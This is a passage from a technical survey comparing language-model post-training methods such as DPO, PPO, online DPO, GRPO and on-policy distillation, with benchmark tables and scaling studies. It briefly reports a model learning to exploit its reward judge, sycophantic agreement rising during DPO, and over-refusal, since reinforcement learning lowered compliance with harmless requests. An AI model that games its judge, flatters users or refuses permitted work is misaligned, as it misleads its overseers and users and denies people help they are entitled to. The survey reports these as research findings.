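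They started from Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every possible next token and favours the token with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, most tokens never follow a given context in the data, so their estimates can be badly wrong. If all the tokens were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would on average be about four standard deviations too high. A model that talks to users during training will try the overrated token, and the reward it receives will correct the estimate. Stored data provides no such correction, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier tokens. One model rewarded for asking questions ended up producing only questions, such as "where did you say to me?"

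Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model, much like the one in RLHF, and made the reward estimates deliberately pessimistic. Eighty people rated the resulting chatbots more highly than ones trained with an existing offline method. The study did not include a chatbot trained on fresh replies. DPO does not estimate future rewards, so it cannot overestimate them, but it also cannot try out replies that are missing from the data.

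### PPO against DPO

By 2024 DPO was doing well on academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial chatbots used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that the academic PPO baselines were badly tuned. They trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF dialogues and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. They also used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with those of the SFT model.

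| | Reward | Wins against SFT | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

Iterative DPO, which trains on new replies labelled by a reward model, closed more than half of the gap in reward. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's replies better than DPO's 42% of the time and worse 30% of the time. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%.

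They also used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The preferred reply was the safer one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. The first four rows of the table add one change at a time. Helpfulness is relative to an existing model trained on the same dataset.

| Training | Safe replies | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe replies first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
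| No pairs with two unsafe replies | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| No pairs with two safe replies | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, with SFT on safe replies first | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's results depended heavily on how well the preference pairs suited the starting model. Dropping the pairs with two safe replies removed the only labels that rewarded helpfulness, which explains the fall in the fourth row. With fresh replies, DPO matched PPO in safety but not in helpfulness.

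The differences were much larger on programming problems. The reward for PPO came from running each program against tests, so PPO needed no reward model. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model could make 1,000 attempts at each problem and submit ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after DPO. The DPO model's training had broken down and it wrote meaningless fragments of code, so its score is little evidence of how DPO compares when it works. The iterative version may also have had unsuitable pairs. On APPS, a similar benchmark, it used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer whenever the model had found none, so many of its pairs still contained text the model would hardly ever write.

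Xu and colleagues were right that tuning matters for PPO, at least for code. PPO with a small batch cut the pass rate on the easiest APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages (how much better each reply did than predicted), using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even without them PPO scored well above DPO.

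Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with SFT, and trained it with both methods on each of five preference datasets. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks. Before this training, Tülu 2 scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
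| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 6.3 points.

PPO's lead over DPO was largest in coding, at 2.9 points. It led by 1.3 points in reasoning, possibly because PPO models more often worked through problems step by step, and trailed by 2.5 points on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. The two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other on each of the other four datasets. The most relevant result for conversation is probably AlpacaEval 2, where PPO models led by an average of 3.4 points,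 although the wider group of instruction-following tests showed almost no difference.

Well-run PPO seems to beat standard DPO by a little on average and by more on code. But PPO also differs from DPO in its loss, its separate scorer and its use of fresh replies, and neither study isolates how much each difference contributes.

### One loss, two sources of replies

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss throughout and changed only where the replies came from. The loss, IPO, sets a target for the gap between two replies. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled the reply pairs in four public datasets. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those pairs. For the on-policy runs, a separate preference model trained on the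 same pairs and then labelled new replies from the policy as it trained. Neither setup used extra human judgements.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, on-policy training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness, even though the offline runs were tuned more, with several learning rates and penalty strengths tried.

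On-policy training sees a wider range of replies, but this alone doesn't explain its advantage. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an on-policy run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline on the result. Replaying the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the on-policy run exactly. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. So it also matters that a policy trains on a reply at about the time when it would write that reply.

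Better replies did not help offline training either. When the finished on-policy model wrote both replies in every pair, the replies were very good, but the offline policy barely improved on the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one reply came from the SFT model, where training starts.

Another possible explanation was accuracy at judging pairs. The separate preference models judged pairs more accurately than the offline policies, whose log-ratios were read as rewards. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, and the on-policy models wrote better replies even though they were no better than chance at judging the stored pairs.

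The results changed somewhat with a simpler loss that used SFT on the better of two replies. Fresh replies still did better on most of the datasets, but the shuffled pairs now did as well as the on-policy run. A plausible reason is that imitating a good reply is useful at any time, whereas making a reply the model no longer writes even less likely shifts probability to other replies without fixing a current fault.

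### Fresh replies and a push against bad ones

The methods in this report differ in whether they use fresh replies and whether they actively lower the probability of bad ones.

| | Stored replies | Fresh replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Only raises good replies** | SFT on preferred replies | RAFT |
| **Also lowers bad replies** | DPO, IPO | PPO, online DPO |

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested both factors in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They invented tasks in which the reward depended only on a reply's length, so they always knew the true reward. In one task, the best reply was as short as possible, which the reference model rarely produced. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the reference model produced very often.

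The experiments varied freshness by sampling replies in larger or smaller batches while keeping the size of each update the same. With a large batch, the policy has changed by the time it trains on the last replies. Fresher replies made PPO learn faster on the short-reply task but made little difference on the average-length task. The effect of training against bad replies followed the same pattern. DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the preferred replies when the best replies were rare, and tied with it when they were common.

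The benefits of the two factors also added up. On the short-reply task, DPO on fresh replies learned faster and ended up performing better than offline DPO, PPO, or training on fresh replies without the push.

Real preferences look more like the short-reply task, since people often prefer replies much longer than a model's initial ones. On AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher replies again gave higher rewards, and offline DPO improved the model more than SFT on preferred replies did. These results help explain why the published comparisons disagree. If a model already gives good replies most of the time, carefully selecting replies and training the model to imitate them may be enough.

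PPO could train on somewhat stale replies, taking eight update steps on each batch with no loss of quality, because it ignores replies whose probability has changed too much since it sampled them. Best-of-N training improved with a second step on each batch but got worse with many more.

### How fresh replies need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful comparison for conversation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on chat and on mathematics. One copy of the model generates replies while another trains, and the first copy receives the latest parameters every s updates. DPO is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the first copy is never updated. Values in between are semi-online, which is like iterative DPO with much shorter rounds.

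They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that has become common for training reasoning models. It replaces the value function with a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A(y^i) = r(y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y^j)$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. DPO uses one correct and one incorrect answer, chosen at random from the group. Neither method gets a training signal from a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.

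For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a known one. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored replies to real users' prompts, and DPO paired the best reply with the worst. The mathematics columns give accuracy, and the chat columns give scores from GPT-4 judges.

| | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
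| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On all four tests, offline DPO gained roughly half as much as online DPO. The two versions share a loss and a scorer, so the other half of the gain comes from keeping the replies up to date. Replacing DPO's loss with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, brought no consistent benefit. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on mathematics, and each led on one of the two chat benchmarks.

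DPO matched reinforcement learning on mathematics when it used the model's own answers and an accurate checker. Its collapse on competition programming therefore may not mean that its loss is unsuited to tasks whose answers can be checked.

For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the writer every 100 steps (s = 100) worked as well as updating it at every step, but for chat this interval was too unstable to use. Semi-online training lets the writer produce replies for many updates in parallel without waiting for the trainer.

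The chat results deserve more caution. The reward model gave higher scores to long replies, and replies grew longer during online training. The researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval corrects its win rate for length, but neither adjustment removes every bias that a reward model and an AI judge might share. Switching to online training raised scores by 30 points on AlpacaEval but only 12 on Arena-Hard. The experiments also used only one starting model.

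Like iterative DPO, online DPO needs a reward model for conversation, and it also has to generate replies throughout training.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The advantage of fresh replies is hardest to explain when the scorer learned from the same pairs as DPO, as in the IPO experiments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward model to the pairs can only lose information about people's preferences, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. They prove that RLHF and direct training on the pairs give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the true optimum in both cases. This holds regardless of how few pairs there are or which replies they cover.

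Another of their results shows that fresh replies are useless without a way to tell good from bad. They consider a method that treats human-written replies as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. With a simple linear loss, penalising the model's samples has no effect on average, so the method reduces to SFT on the human-written replies. Suppose a model gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and each reply has its own logit. Penalising a sample of A lowers A's logit by 0.2, and penalising a sample of B raises A's logit by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

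Their preferred explanation is that judging a reply is often easier than writing one. A reward model for summaries might only have to detect whether the main event is included, while the policy has to learn to write a suitable summary of every post. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn the simple rule, and RLHF then searches only policies that score well under it. DPO searches all policies directly and may fit the same comparisons in a way that doesn't generalise. This agrees with the earlier calculation by Shi and colleagues, in which a reward model needed far fewer comparisons than DPO when only a few features affected the reward.

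Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both online and offline training. They report evidence against three alternatives to their own hypothesis: that online methods stay closer to the reference model, that sampling makes the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from more varied data. They do not rule these out completely, but say their own hypothesis has the least evidence against it.

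The ease of judging cannot fully explain the mathematics results. A program judged the answers for both offline and online DPO, so neither had to learn how to judge. Online DPO also received the program's verdict on each new answer, which was information from outside the model that the stored answers did not contain. The same applies to some extent to the chat experiment, because its reward model had already learned from other people's comparisons. The ease of judging is a better explanation when the scorer and the policy start from the same pairs, as in ordinary RLHF.

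### Forgetting

Training a model on its own replies may also disturb its other abilities less than SFT on replies from another source. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training that removes the wrong answers and keeps the two kinds of correct answer in proportion moves the model by a KL divergence of −log 0.31 ≈ 1.2. SFT on a human-written answer in the unfamiliar style, continued until the model always gives it, moves it by log 100 ≈ 4.6. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has changed more. The argument depends on who wrote the answers, so it applies equally to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

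However, fresh replies do not prevent forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues' model fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500 after online DPO on chat alone. Training on mathematics alone raised its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 27.8 to 34.9. The order of training also affected the results.

| Online DPO on | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
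| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Mixing the tasks preserved nearly all of the gain in mathematics and did better on Arena-Hard than training on chat alone. The experiment had no SFT model trained on the same tasks, so it does not show whether SFT would have caused more forgetting.

### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation keeps the fresh replies but does without a reward model. A student model writes a reply, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, computes how probable it finds each of the student's tokens. The student then trains to reduce its KL divergence from the teacher on text that the student wrote:

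$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) sets out, each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%, while the teacher gives them 2% and 98%. The next token's advantage is log(0.02/0.6) = −3.4 if the student writes "Sydney" and log(0.98/0.4) = +0.9 if it writes "Canberra". The earlier words, on which the two models agree, get advantages near zero, whereas a preference label would apply to the whole sentence.

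The method is closer to RLHF than it looks. If one puts β log(π_T/π_ref), the teacher's implicit reward in DPO's terms, into the RLHF objective, the reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

Imitating the teacher on the student's own text is therefore RLHF with the teacher as the reward. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also shows that the usual update has the same form as REINFORCE. Unlike REINFORCE, this update scores each token separately, so it doesn't penalize a token for the mistakes it leads to later.

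This makes distillation useful for separating the possible causes of DPO's deficit, but only together with online DPO. Both methods use fresh replies, but distillation keeps a reinforcement learning update without the learned reward model, while online DPO keeps the reward model without that update.

The natural comparison for on-policy distillation is SFT on replies that the teacher wrote. An SFT student learns to continue the teacher's text, but not text that contains its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of tokens, only 37% of its 100-token replies will be error-free, and after the first error it is continuing text unlike anything it trained on. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits on-policy distillation with reducing these compounding errors. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this standard argument carries over easily to language models, which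 cannot take back a token, though a model can still learn to write a correction. The comparison with SFT also doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh replies, because the two losses measure the KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might say, while on-policy distillation penalises it for saying things the teacher would not, so a student trained on-policy can lose some of the teacher's variety.

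Most of the computation goes into generating the student's replies and running the teacher over them. The teacher only scores the replies, and it can score all the tokens of a finished reply in one pass. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so *Muted Distillation* compares them only on the token the student chose. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, or about one in 3,000 of the scores for a vocabulary of 50,000.

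The gains in conversation have been uneven. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a version of this method in which the teacher is the model itself, given the user's follow-up message. This training improved Qwen3-4B on general instructions but made it slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Self-distillation on mathematics also produced the endless loops that He, Yi and colleagues corrected with an unlikelihood loss.

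A teacher model's scores can be unreliable on text it would be very unlikely to generate. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's reply, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that developers need to check the teacher's scores on the student's text. Reward models have the same weakness when a policy's replies move away from the ones they were trained on.

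The method also needs a teacher that already behaves well, which developers must train another way. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialised teachers, where each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. A developer could train one model for conversation and another for mathematics, then teach both skills to a single student using the student's own replies.

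## Effects of scale, and what developers use

Most comparisons of these methods used one dataset and one model, often with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The method that performs best in such a comparison may not do so with a larger model or more data. Few studies vary model size or the amount of data while holding everything else constant.

### Learning to judge at different sizes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training models on pairs of a better and a worse text. Some models imitated the better text, using the ordinary likelihood loss. Others learned to score each text, using the same loss as a reward model in RLHF. The study tested how well models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, could tell good texts from bad ones.

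Learning to score did much better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as choosing between two summaries or finding the most sensible continuation of an event, and its lead often grew with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a program passes its tests.

Askell and colleagues find this intuitive. When quality varies by degree, imitation must rely on either a few excellent examples or many mediocre ones, whereas correct programs are all worth copying. Conversation seems closer to the first kind of task, which supports using comparisons for it. But the models in these experiments only judged texts and did not learn to write better ones, so the results are more relevant to reward models and best-of-N than to DPO.

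Larger models also learned more from a small number of comparisons. The researchers first trained some of the scoring models on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reversals of vandalism on Wikipedia. When the final task had only 500 comparisons, this extra training significantly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones.

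The study also tested a cheap alternative to preference training. Two of the researchers wrote a prompt of 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. It improved the models' choices between good and bad replies, and helped large models more than small ones. On Python problems it made small models worse, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better with it. The researchers then trained models to make the same predictions without the prompt. If C is the prompt and X the text that follows, the loss is

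$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

They call this context distillation. It needs no human judgements of replies, but it can only teach behaviour that a prompt already brings out.

### Eight algorithms on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms by further training instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT used the dataset's worked solutions, while the preference losses used pairs of model-written answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems for six of the algorithms. Online RL here is a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token.

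| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Online RL | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

Online RL performed best and SimPO worst at 1.5 billion parameters, but SimPO performed best at 7 billion, where SFT barely improved on the starting model. Online RL took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters, and Li did not run it on the two larger models, so it is unclear whether it would still lead at those sizes. Its results also depended heavily on the version of GRPO. The two other versions, which compute the loss over whole answers, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters.

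Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters comes from formatting. The main scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li compares them with scores from a more lenient scorer. With the lenient scorer, SimPO scores 4.9 points lower, presumably because the scorer sometimes picks out the wrong number, and SFT scores 3.9 points higher. This nearly closes the 9.4-point gap, leaving SimPO at about 81% and SFT at about 80%. Formatting made little difference at 1.5 billion parameters, so SimPO's poor result there must have another cause.

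The results at 3 billion parameters are even harder to interpret. The untrained model got 62.9% of problems right by the lenient standard and 10.7% by the strict one. SFT raised the strict score to 18.4% and DPO raised it to 14.4%, while SimPO lowered it to 6.9%.

Li also trained the largest models differently, using LoRA at 7 billion parameters but updating all the parameters of the smaller models in the table. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. This is some evidence that size matters more than LoRA, but the formatting problem at 3 billion parameters weakens it. Each method also had effectively one run at 7 billion parameters, because an error in the data-shuffling code made repeated runs identical. Li corrected the error and repeated the comparison at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at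 7 billion.

None of this training was for dialogue, and its effects did not carry over to other tasks. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 points of one another. On three general reasoning tests, all the trained models averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 versions of the DPO loss, including plain DPO, using five random seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, followed by DPOP at 53.6%, but neither was significantly better than plain DPO. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 38.2%.

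This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. With 19 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19 = 0.0026, which ORPO (0.013) and DPOP (0.019) did not meet. DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five runs of each loss, a test this strict reliably detects only differences of about seven points or more. It would usually miss a real gain of four points. Li puts the effect of changing the loss at about one point, but the averages in the study range from 38% to 54%.

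ORPO's lead is plausible because its loss includes an SFT term, and plain SFT also beat DPO at this size. There is some doubt, though, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values for every seed, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy listed for all of them.

SimPO's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Its loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, and Li set β to 0.1 and the required margin γ to 0.5. To reach that margin, the preferred reply's average log-probability per token must be 0.5/0.1 = 5 higher than the rejected reply's, which typically makes its tokens e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable. Hardly any pair will reach that gap, so the loss keeps giving every pair almost the same weight, whereas DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its replies grows. Li did not tune the losses individually, so the study compares one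 setting of each.

Even so, the results give reason to doubt small reported gains from new losses, especially when researchers test them at only one model size. *TUR-DPO* (2026), for example, tests its version of DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and leaves 13 billion and above to future work.

There is less evidence on how the older losses scale. The main experiments on unlikelihood training and CRINGE do not vary model size alone, so they don't show a trend. Feedback collected with 3-billion-parameter chatbots helped improve one with 175 billion, which suggests that labels can stay useful after the model they were collected with is replaced. In the 2023 pretraining runs with filtering and tagging, toxicity was still falling when training ended, but those models had only 124 million parameters.

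### More comparisons

Aouad and colleagues studied how far additional preference data can improve replies. Their theory treats the task as a search for the best of many replies, whose true rewards are independent and follow a normal distribution. If Δ is the gain in average true reward over the original model, then

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of replies relevant to any one prompt.

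The logarithm appears for the same reason that best-of-N gives diminishing returns, since M comparisons include at most 2M replies to choose from. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 15%, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by another 12%.

The formula also suggests that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can optimise further, increasing K by about log 10 = 2.3. Allowing less divergence than the data support gives up some of the gain, while allowing too much may lead the dialogue model to exploit errors in the reward model.

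To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and used those to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each test prompt. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The experiment therefore shows that gains grow slowly, but it hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

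Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the gain may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, and they left human preferences and policy training to future work.

DPO may not follow even this slow curve. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose data and training code the Allen Institute for AI has published. The researchers found that DPO's results did not steadily improve as they added pairs, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune and used about 260,000 pairs for the chat models. Adding more coding prompts unexpectedly lowered coding scores.

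### Better comparisons

Ettinger and colleagues argue that the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected replies matters more than the quality of either. Their simplest method takes the preferred reply from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Further SFT on the larger model's replies made their reasoning model perform worse, but the same replies helped when DPO contrasted them with bad ones.

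They learned the same lesson from pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. They first updated an older pipeline with a stronger judge and stronger models to write the replies, and the results got worse. They suspect that nearly all the replies were now good, so there was little to learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected ones. They fixed this by including replies from weak models for every prompt and using the worst reply as the rejected one.

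However, making the gap as wide as possible does not always help. Developers who sample many replies from one model often pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that this method brings no improvement as the number of samples per prompt grows, while choosing pairs by where their rewards fall in the overall distribution gave steady gains. The two findings may be compatible. Strong models give replies that differ too little, but the worst of many samples may be a failure that the model hardly ever produces, and making such a failure rarer achieves nothing.

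Pairing replies from two models of very different sizes can also teach unintended behavior. Larger models write longer replies, so training on these pairs rewards length. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

Sycophancy is harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled during DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Pairing a strong model's replies with a weak model's raised the rate more than using pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The strong-and-weak method is cheap because it skips judging the replies, but this also leaves any other differences between them unchecked.

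### SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning

Recent developers have mostly combined the substitutes with reinforcement learning instead of choosing one or the other. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an earlier training recipe from the same institute, both use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model.

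| | SFT | DPO added | RL added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO doubled the chat score, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. All of the gain in programming came from reinforcement learning. Safety hardly changed after SFT. These results suggest why a developer would keep both DPO and reinforcement learning, but the table does not show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO, because each stage starts from the result of the last.

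In the last stage, about 29% of the prompts for the chat models are general conversation rather than tasks with checkable answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores each reply to these prompts between 0 and 1. This resembles RLHF, but a general-purpose model with written instructions replaces the reward model fitted to human comparisons. The developers also dropped the KL penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. This suggests that the penalty is less essential than it seemed in 2022, at least when programs check many of the answers.

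Generating fresh replies still took more computing power than training on them, about five times as much for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger open-weight model, Beam, in unusual detail. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Its developers filtered pornography, sensitive personal information and duplicates out of the pretraining text, but put off filtering for specific harms until future models. They then trained two teacher models from the same checkpoint, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for safety, accuracy and conversation.

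The safety training begins with a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model receives the company's safety policy along with a request and writes several answers with its reasoning. A judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy, and the teacher trains on the result without seeing the policy. Like the context distillation of 2021, this method aims to reproduce a prompt's effect without including the prompt.

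The safety and conversation teacher then goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage between them. Reflection AI gives a simple model of how the two stages interact. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of replies, and its reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives, its log-odds L change at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

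where κη is a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour found in 1% of replies therefore grows about 25 times more slowly than an equally well-rewarded one found in half of them. SFT sets the starting frequency, and reinforcement learning amplifies what it rewards. A related formula, fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Before it was trained to admit ignorance, the model rarely declined to answer, so reinforcement learning had few admissions of ignorance to reward. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a small set of examples, two thirds of which were admissions of ignorance. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Confident errors became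 less common, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. Supporters of RLHF had hoped for this kind of correction, but here reinforcement learning needed supervised examples to get started.

Reflection AI likens its helpfulness training to RLHF. Every two weeks, people rated replies from the latest models on 200 to 300 prompts. The developers used these ratings to calibrate a judge, a language model that set the reward by comparing each new reply with a fixed one. The first version of this training improved the model for a while, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. Stronger judges, better comparison replies and penalties for specific tricks fixed this. In a final check, people preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% predicted by the automated comparison.

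After SFT on data from both teachers, the last stage merges them into one student by on-policy distillation. SFT alone did not recover the abilities of both teachers. During distillation, prompts about safety and conversation go to one teacher, prompts about mathematics and programming go to the other, and the two share prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions.

Reinforcement learning raised the SFT model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

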